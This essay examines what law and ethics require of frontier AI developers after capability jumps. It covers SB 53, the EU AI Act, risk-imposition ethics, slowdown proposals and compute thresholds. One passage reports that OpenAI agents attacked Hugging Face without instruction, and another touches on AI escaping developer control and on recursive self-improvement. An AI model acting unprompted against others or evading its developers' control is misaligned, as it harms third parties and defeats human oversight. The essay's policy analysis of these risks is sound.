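# Duties of companies developing transformative AI: what law and ethics require when capabilities jump

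## Capability jumps and the rules that apply to AI developers

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. They cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and they find out largely by testing it. Often the model is only modestly better than the previous one, but occasionally it is far more capable and the existing precautions are no longer adequate. The company's duties to governments, the public and its own staff then depend on a mix of recent statutes, the company's own promises, much older negligence rules, and ethics.

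Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on effects, nobody could apply it with confidence on the day a model finishes training. SB 53, California's statute on advanced AI, does not use the term. Legislators have instead written their rules for frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. California law identifies these models by their training compute, which must exceed 10^26 arithmetic operations.

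A capability jump is an increase in a model's abilities large enough to make earlier tests, safeguards or rules inadequate. Whether a gain counts as a jump therefore depends partly on the precautions already in place. A company that prepared for a much stronger model has less to redo than one that expected only a slight improvement.

### How fast a jump can come

Scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, puts models into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from the foundation's Standard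 harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves through the same plain interface for every company's models. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the same harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so Astra's score was about eight times as high.

Many reports gave a higher figure for Astra, 99.9%. That result comes from a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Next Web compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and later pointed out that the two numbers come from different tests. For measuring progress over time, 62.7% is the right figure. But changing the software around the model raised its score by 37 points, and with its reasoning effort set to "none" it scored 35.2% on one harness and 96.7% on the other.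 A developer that tests a model in one setup and releases it in another could therefore miss a jump altogether, and so could a regulator whose rules apply only when a company trains a new model.

The benchmark does not measure help with weapons, hacking or escape from a developer's control, which are the kinds of event that California's law is about. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but stressed that the benchmark's games have a narrow format with fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and that it was not claiming the model was AGI (artificial general intelligence). It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

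Developers use other tests for those. The software developer Simon Willison collected OpenAI's own figures for two security tests. From Sol to Astra, the score rose from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench and from 30.3% to 42.4% on ExploitGym. The ExploitGym gain is much smaller than the gain on the games. Astra got the maximum score on ExploitBench, so that test can't measure how much more the model can do. A jump on a general benchmark gives a company good reason to repeat its danger tests at once, but it is a poor substitute for them.

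### Must, has promised to, ought to

A developer in this position has duties under statute, its own voluntary commitments, general law and ethics. These duties differ mainly in who can hold the company to them.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy for assessing and reducing severe risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a developer fails to do so, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, without having to show that anyone was harmed.

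Voluntary commitments are things a company has promised to do. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges on managing severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine such instruments. It counts 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments and places the commitments among the lightest of the nine. A company that breaks such a promise usually risks little beyond its reputation.

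Some promises acquire legal force. A large developer violates SB 53 if it departs from its own published framework. In the European Union, a company that signs the official Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can use the code to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses that easier way to show compliance. Its duties under the Act stay the same.

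General law also imposes duties, though much vaguer ones. It includes negligence, product liability and the duties of company directors, and it applies to developers of AI models of any size, just as it applies to carmakers. Its central idea is the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. A court normally decides what was reasonable only after somebody has been hurt and has sued. SB 53's duties add to those under other law and do not limit existing remedies. In the act's opening findings, the legislature also declared that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This declaration creates no duty by itself, but a plaintiff's lawyer could well quote it.

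A capability jump could matter in court on the question of foreseeability. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calling the model "a meaningful step change". A developer that advertises a leap in ability will find it harder to argue later that the model's abilities surprised it, although knowing that a model is skilled at unfamiliar games is not the same as foreseeing a particular harm.

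Ethics concerns what a company *ought to* do, whether or not a law or a promise requires it. No one can fine a company for an ethical failing. Ethical duties matter most where the law has gaps, and those gaps are large. SB 53, for example, does not forbid a company to release a model that it has found to be dangerous.

Statutes, voluntary agreements, negligence law and ethics can all bear on a single decision, such as whether to let outsiders test a new model before release. California requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but does not require them to use any. Several companies have nonetheless agreed to give a federal testing body early access. If the model later injures people, a court might ask whether a reasonable developer would have sought an outside test. If the company has reason to think the model is unusually dangerous, there is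 a strong ethical case for seeking such a test even though the statute does not require it.

### The instruments and their status

The table gives the position on 4 December 2026. It leaves out pending bills.

| Instrument | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted law (2024); duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks specific to such models |
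| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published 10 July 2025 | Gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Enacted law; in force since January 2026 | Requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports within 15 days; protects whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Sets similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration with a new state office |
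| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted law; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Sets similar duties and adds yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| US federal arrangements | Voluntary; executive order of June 2026 and agreements with individual companies | Let the government test models before release |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Enacted law; in force since 22 January 2026 | Requires risk assessment and risk reduction for AI systems above a compute threshold |
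| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding administrative rules; in force since 15 August 2023 | Require security assessments and algorithm filings for services that can influence public opinion |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with developers |

California's is the only one of the three American state laws on frontier AI that binds anyone yet. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says the New York and Illinois laws both start at the beginning of 2027. A company that finishes a surprisingly strong model in December 2026 will therefore be subject only to California's law at first, and to all three a month later. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has already opened its registration portal and that its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

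The state laws resemble one another because their drafters borrowed from earlier ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, moved closer to California's law. One remaining difference is the rulemaking power it gives to an office within the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois then built on both laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three together could become a de facto national standard.

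CSIS compared nine instruments, including some from outside the United States, and found that all of them include four measures: a safety framework, publication of that framework, an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk. The instruments differ more over which companies, models and harms they cover.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies as signatories. They include the large American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, as well as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The other 13 are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the EU AI Act's transparency and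 copyright requirements. Meta is not on the list. It had announced before the first companies signed that it would not sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported.

The Safety and Security chapter is the one that matters for capability jumps. It covers only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, so it may never apply to most of the 21.

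### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's law followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024 and would have gone much further. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers, before they began training a large model, to have the means to shut it down completely and promptly. They would also have had to take reasonable care against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or a cyberattack. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from using one themselves except for training, testing or legal compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

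Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He still accepted much of the case for regulation, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

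On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading figures in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The report he commissioned, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, also wrote the new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

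SB 53 omits the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the specific duty of reasonable care and the compulsory audits. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for audits by outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. In place of these rules, the law requires developers to publish, to report and to follow their own frameworks.

SB 53 reduced the duties in SB 1047 but changed its scope much less than Newsom's veto message suggested. It keeps the figure of 10^26 operations, replaces the training-cost test with a company-revenue test for its heavier duties, and still leaves out small specialised models. The legislature conceded in its findings that such models might eventually need a separate law, and it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. But Newsom's main stated objection to the bill he vetoed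 applies almost as well to the law he signed.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the lighter design. AI changes so fast, they argue, that an early rule may entrench the wrong policy and a late one may leave people exposed. It is therefore better to let companies design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the power to check it. The argument is a reasonable one, but it leans heavily on the checking, and that is the part of SB 1047 that California cut back. The same report concedes that the state needs stronger means of evaluating models. (Some of its contributors have since gone to work for Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the companies' reports.)

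Congress has enacted no general statute on frontier AI. The closest thing to a federal regime grew out of a capability jump. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human help. The White House briefly considered making government review compulsory before release, but CSIS reports that the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, has separate agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

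So far, the federal government has tried to override the state laws with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). None of these is a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is still pending. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

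## What developers owe to the people they put at risk

Even when the law allows a company to release a dangerous model, the company still has to decide whether the release is morally acceptable. Philosophers treat this as a question of risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm. Almost everyone imposes some risk on others. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* uses the example of driving. Most people think driving is wrong if it carries a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in 1 billion. Standard moral theories have trouble explaining where the line between those numbers falls.

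A frontier developer is in a similar position to the driver, but the possible harm is far larger and could reach people who have never dealt with the company. Some of those involved also put the odds of harm far above 1 in 1 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares pursuing superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence) to Russian roulette.

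Amodei's estimate covers the whole future of AI, not a single model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build the technology and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, developers owe more, because they have less excuse for leaving a risk high when they can lower it.

### Expected benefit, rights and fairness

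One approach is to weigh expected benefits against expected harms. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose a company expects a new model to save 50 lives through better medicine but also sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of it helping to cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 10 lives, so the company should release the model. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 100 lives and the company should hold it back. The company cannot determine from a benchmark score which probability is right.

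Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that even when experts give exact probabilities, most of the risk for everyone else may be that the experts are wrong. The experts who know most about a new AI model usually work for the company that wants to sell it.

Critics also object to the method itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is lower in the second case, so the method requires choosing it and doesn't allow extra caution about large disasters. It would also require exposing one person to a 90% chance of death rather than a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is less than 1. Many people would find that unfair to the one person.

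A company that releases a poorly tested model treats the public badly, even if it is lucky and no harm follows. Some utilitarians would disagree, because they judge a risky decision by what actually happens. On their view, sending a heavy load across a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse was the right decision if the bridge held, which few people accept.

A second approach starts from people's rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether imposing even a slight risk of a rights-violating harm also violates someone's rights. If it does, nobody may drive through a town or do many other ordinary things. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. A rights theorist can set a threshold below which a risk violates no right, or can allow some infringements and require compensation for them. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems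 with both solutions.

Compensation works especially badly for the harms frontier developers worry about. Nobody can compensate the dead, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company owns. The threshold is more useful here, even though nobody knows exactly where to put it. The paralysis problem is about very small risks. Someone unsure whether a 1 in 1 million chance of killing a stranger is too high can still say that a 1 in 10 chance is too high.

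People may accept risks for themselves, but requiring everyone's actual consent to risks imposed by others would give each resident of a town a veto over every driver. Some philosophers therefore ask what people *would* agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest expected utility. So hypothetical consent gives no single answer, and the Stanford entry concludes that it adds little to the assessment of real risks. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, sought a collective substitute for individual consent. It called for a moratorium on superintelligence that would not be lifted without strong public support, and more than 50,000 people had signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

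Contractualist philosophers hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, but they disagree about what this requires when the action is risky. On the *ex ante* view, each person must be able to accept the risk beforehand. On the *ex post* view, the action must also be justifiable to whoever ends up harmed. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the *ex post* view as worth taking seriously, while accepting that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

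The *ex ante* view usually makes public risks easy to justify. If a vaccine will kill one person in a million, each person faces only a one-in-a-million chance of death and probably gains overall. That reasoning fails for a disaster that would kill everyone, because each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens.

Hansson bases his own proposal on fairness. He holds that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. He considers a risk acceptable when it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this standard, since most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from cars.

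Frontier AI meets this standard less well. The public cannot impose a comparable risk on the developers. Investors and staff gain early and in proportion to their stake, while the promised benefits to everyone else, such as cures for diseases, are large but uncertain. This account seems the most useful of the three because it considers how gains and losses are distributed. It is also demanding, since a company cannot create an equitable system by itself. But a company can reduce the risk, tell people honestly how large it thinks the risk is, let outsiders check, and make sure it could pay for the harms that money can repair.

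### Acting before there is proof

After a capability jump, a company will often have worrying signs but no proof. The precautionary principle addresses this situation, and it has many versions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. A group of scientists, lawyers and others who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further, calling for precautionary measures even against unproven threats to health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

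Hansson uses a revolver to illustrate why people want more certainty when the stakes rise. A man checks a revolver and says he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he can sensibly say no, even though the evidence has not changed. A capability jump raises the stakes for a developer in the same way.

Some philosophers turn precaution into a precise rule called maximin, under which decision-makers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This would be far too cautious if applied to every decision. Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the rejected options have unacceptable worst outcomes, the threat is realistic, and the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.

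The first condition plainly fits a frontier model after a jump, and people who take the danger seriously will say that the next two do as well. The last is the hardest to meet, because the possible gains include saving lives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The main objection to precaution in AI is that, if his forecast is even roughly right, many people would die during a long delay of diseases that could have been cured.

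Minimax regret gives more weight to missed benefits. The decision-maker compares each outcome with the best one achievable in the same circumstances, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Hansson's example is a dying lake that a chemical might save, though it would harm the animals that drink there. He values the lake's death at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because using the chemical and losing the lake anyway would score −17, compared with −12 for doing nothing. Minimax regret favours using the chemical, because doing nothing when it would have worked leaves a regret of 7, while using it without saving the lake leaves a regret of only 5.

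The two rules will usually lead to the same decision about whether to delay an AI model briefly. If the model is dangerous, early release could cause a catastrophe. If it is safe, waiting three months means losing three months of its benefits, which is a real but limited loss. A company that waits can still release the model later, but it cannot undo a mass-casualty event.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of human extinction. The argument depends on a pause turning into something close to a permanent stop. wolajacy predicts that investors would lose confidence and progress would fall back to the slow pace of hardware improvement. That forecast about financial markets is contestable, and the argument has little bearing on whether one company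 should spend another month testing one model.

David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle calls for reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. Reasonable measures must, among other things, be effective, proportionate and cost-effective. *Precautionary Principle* (Munthe 2020) describes an early debate full of "skepticism and scorn", partly because critics found the principle unclear and impractical. Resnik's wording is still vague, but a company can apply it. Repeating the danger tests after an unexpected jump in capabilities is a small burden compared with the possible harm, while abandoning the model for good would need much stronger evidence.

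### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Developers who accept that their work is dangerous often defend it by pointing to their rivals. The full argument needs several premises:

1. If this company stopped, another would build a similar model at about the same time.
2. The other company would be less careful.
3. This company's participation reduces the total risk by more than it adds through faster competition.
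4. No better option is available, such as an agreement under which everyone slows down.
5. It is permissible to impose a serious risk on people if they would otherwise face a greater one.

Amodei's version of the argument, made as a developer, is that a careful company can reduce the risk from the whole industry, because rivals copy its safety practices and compete for the staff and customers those practices attract. He calls this a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. As evidence, he describes job candidates who told other companies which practice had made them choose Anthropic, after which those companies became more interested in that practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible. He also concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field, which is the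 main difficulty with the third premise.

The first premise is partly true, since rivals do catch up, but not at once. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimated that its model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). If the leaders had held back, they might have gained months for testing and preparing defences. The premise also tends to make itself true, because each company that keeps building on the grounds that others will gives the others the same reason to continue.

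The second premise cannot be true of every developer, though each can believe that it is the careful one. The fifth is a moral claim that people who think in terms of expected benefit will accept more readily than people who think in terms of rights. Someone put at risk by a company can reasonably complain even if another company would have done worse.

A capability jump further weakens the argument that a company's restraint would change little because others would build the same model anyway. A company can make that argument with some confidence when its rivals already sell something equivalent. When it has just moved far ahead, nobody else has built the model yet, so the company has to rely on a forecast of when somebody will.

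The argument also conflicts with the complaint that people will die because of delay. If a rival will soon build an equally capable model, most of the benefits will arrive soon anyway, so a company cannot fully claim both that its restraint would be useless and that it would deprive the world of cures.

The argument can justify continuing when a comparable model from a less careful developer is close, the company's own precautions are demonstrably better, and an agreement is not currently possible. Even then, it justifies only building the model. The company still owes the public thorough testing, protection of the model against theft and misuse, honest warnings, and prompt reports of accidents. A competitor's carelessness does not excuse the company from any of these duties, and a company that drops them to keep up can no longer claim to be the more careful developer.

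A developer must also keep checking whether its premises still hold. Amodei writes that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". That promise would be worth more if it came with a test that outsiders could apply, because as he words it, stopping depends only on the company's own belief.

### The case for slowing down together

If competition stops careful companies from slowing down, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down at once. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally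 slow" the acceleration of AI (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow or stop AI development if necessary. The Decoder pointed out that they did not ask for a pause. This made the statement easier to sign, but left open when anyone should use that ability and who would decide.

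Amodei went further in September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

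In 2023 he considered a slowdown pointless because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making models reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Governments then seek an agreement that includes China. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. So even on his account, part of the duty does not depend on what rivals do. The company can open itself to inspection now while asking governments for help with the steps that require everyone's participation. In November he added an outline for legislation, including "speed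 limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

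Others reject a slowdown altogether. Smaller companies told NPR that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a private agreement would "lock in the advantage" of the companies with the most computing power and money. In September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal to slow development. These concerns about competition are a good reason for governments to supervise any agreement, and for the agreement to limit dangerous abilities rather than market entry, but they don't justify a company skipping its own tests.

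Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his own chief scientist signed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. There is also a technical objection to a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explained in 2023 that computer hardware would keep improving during a pause, so the next models might arrive in one giant jump when it ended. A short pause could therefore cause the kind of capability jump at issue here, unless researchers used the time well or governments also limited the hardware.

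The hardest objection concerns China. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he wants to keep America's lead, and Beijing dismissed the companies' appeals as "fearmongering", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported. Amodei accepts that any agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not be militarily decisive. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which makes it easier for Beijing to see the proposal as a way to preserve America's lead. With both governments opposed, a full collective slowdown looked unlikely in late 2026. This strengthens the premise that somebody else will build the next model and makes the duties a company can meet alone more important.

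### What the ethics codes ask for

Governments, researchers and companies have written ethics codes for AI. A code helps most after a capability jump if it states who must do what and which event triggers that duty.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Researchers and industry figures drew up the Asilomar AI Principles at a conference in 2017. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018. None of these four documents is legally binding.

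| Code | Action | Trigger | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Manage risks throughout a system's life; be able to override, repair or retire it safely | For the second action, a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways | "AI actors", according to their role |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Assess risks and take measures to prevent harm | Possible harm to people, human rights or the environment | States and "AI actors" |
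| Asilomar, capability caution | Avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI | None | Nobody in particular |
| Asilomar, recursive self-improvement | Apply strict safety and control measures | A system designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could lead to rapid growth in quality or quantity | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI Charter | Stop competing with another project and start assisting it | A safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first | OpenAI, with no named officer |

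The Asilomar principle on capability caution states a useful value but doesn't specify actions or triggers. A company that follows it will not plan its safeguards on the assumption that the next model will be only slightly better. The OECD and UNESCO texts list actions and loosely defined triggers, but a sudden rise in capability is not itself a trigger. A company could follow both texts and still disagree with its critics about whether a surprisingly strong model requires it to do anything new.

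The principle on recursive self-improvement comes closer. Amodei now writes that this process is starting across the industry, so the principle may already apply. But the principle doesn't define "strict", and it covers systems *designed* to improve themselves, so a developer could argue that it excludes a general model that happens to be good at AI research.

OpenAI's promise is the most specific of the five. It reverses the replacement argument, since OpenAI undertook to stop competing if a sufficiently careful project was close to building AGI. The company defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But it left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge of whether a rival qualified. The trigger also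 depends on a rival's progress, so a jump in one of OpenAI's own models would not activate it.

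## Which companies, models and harms the laws cover

Whether a developer has duties under the AI statutes depends on how much computing power it used to train the model, how large the company is, and what kind of harm the model might cause. A sudden rise in capability does not by itself trigger duties under the statutes or the ethics codes. California applies all three tests. The EU does not consider company size, but its computing threshold is a tenth of California's and it covers many more kinds of harm.

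### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, a developer can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model processes the token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula, with P in place of N.

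The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and therefore carries systemic risk. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about that many operations (6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13). Training a model with one trillion parameters on the same data takes about 10^26, which is the threshold in California and in the decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act.

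A company can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed comes to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, and 10^26 take about 56 million, or a little over three weeks on 100,000 chips.

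The rule of thumb works for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters at a time, so counting all the parameters would make the estimate too high. The Commission accepts any method that the company believes is accurate within 30%. A company could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that is slightly over the EU's line.

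### What goes into the total

After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model on narrower data and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the computing power used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward its threshold for a frontier model. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its original run and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, though neither stage alone would have passed the threshold.

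The EU's total also includes computing used to produce artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, a method in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The last exclusion matters for capability jumps because a distilled model can acquire much of its parent's ability without the parent's compute counting toward its total. New York's legislators once included a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but dropped it from the final act. CSIS thinks they added it because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025.

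According to the European Commission, a business that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for it in the EU only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. SB 53 has no such fraction, and it counts the compute used in the original training run. Even so, a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the definition refers to computing power that the firm itself "has used, or intends to use".

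Neither total includes the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. The software change that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 would have added nothing to its training compute. A developer can therefore make a model much more capable by giving it better tools or more time to reason, without bringing it any closer to the legal threshold.

Outsiders can do little to check a developer's training compute figure in California because SB 53 does not require the developer to publish it. In the EU, a company that reaches the compute threshold must send a notice that includes its estimate and the method it used.

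### How a fixed number goes out of date

Legislators chose compute partly because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. They knew it was a rough guide to capability. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces part of the AI Act's preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations", and the Commission's guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy".

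Training compute becomes a less accurate measure of a model's ability as training methods improve, because developers can get the same ability from fewer operations. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer can match it two years later with 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25, which is just above the EU's threshold and far below California's. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the figure is 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below both. A model with the same ability would fall below the EU's threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one.

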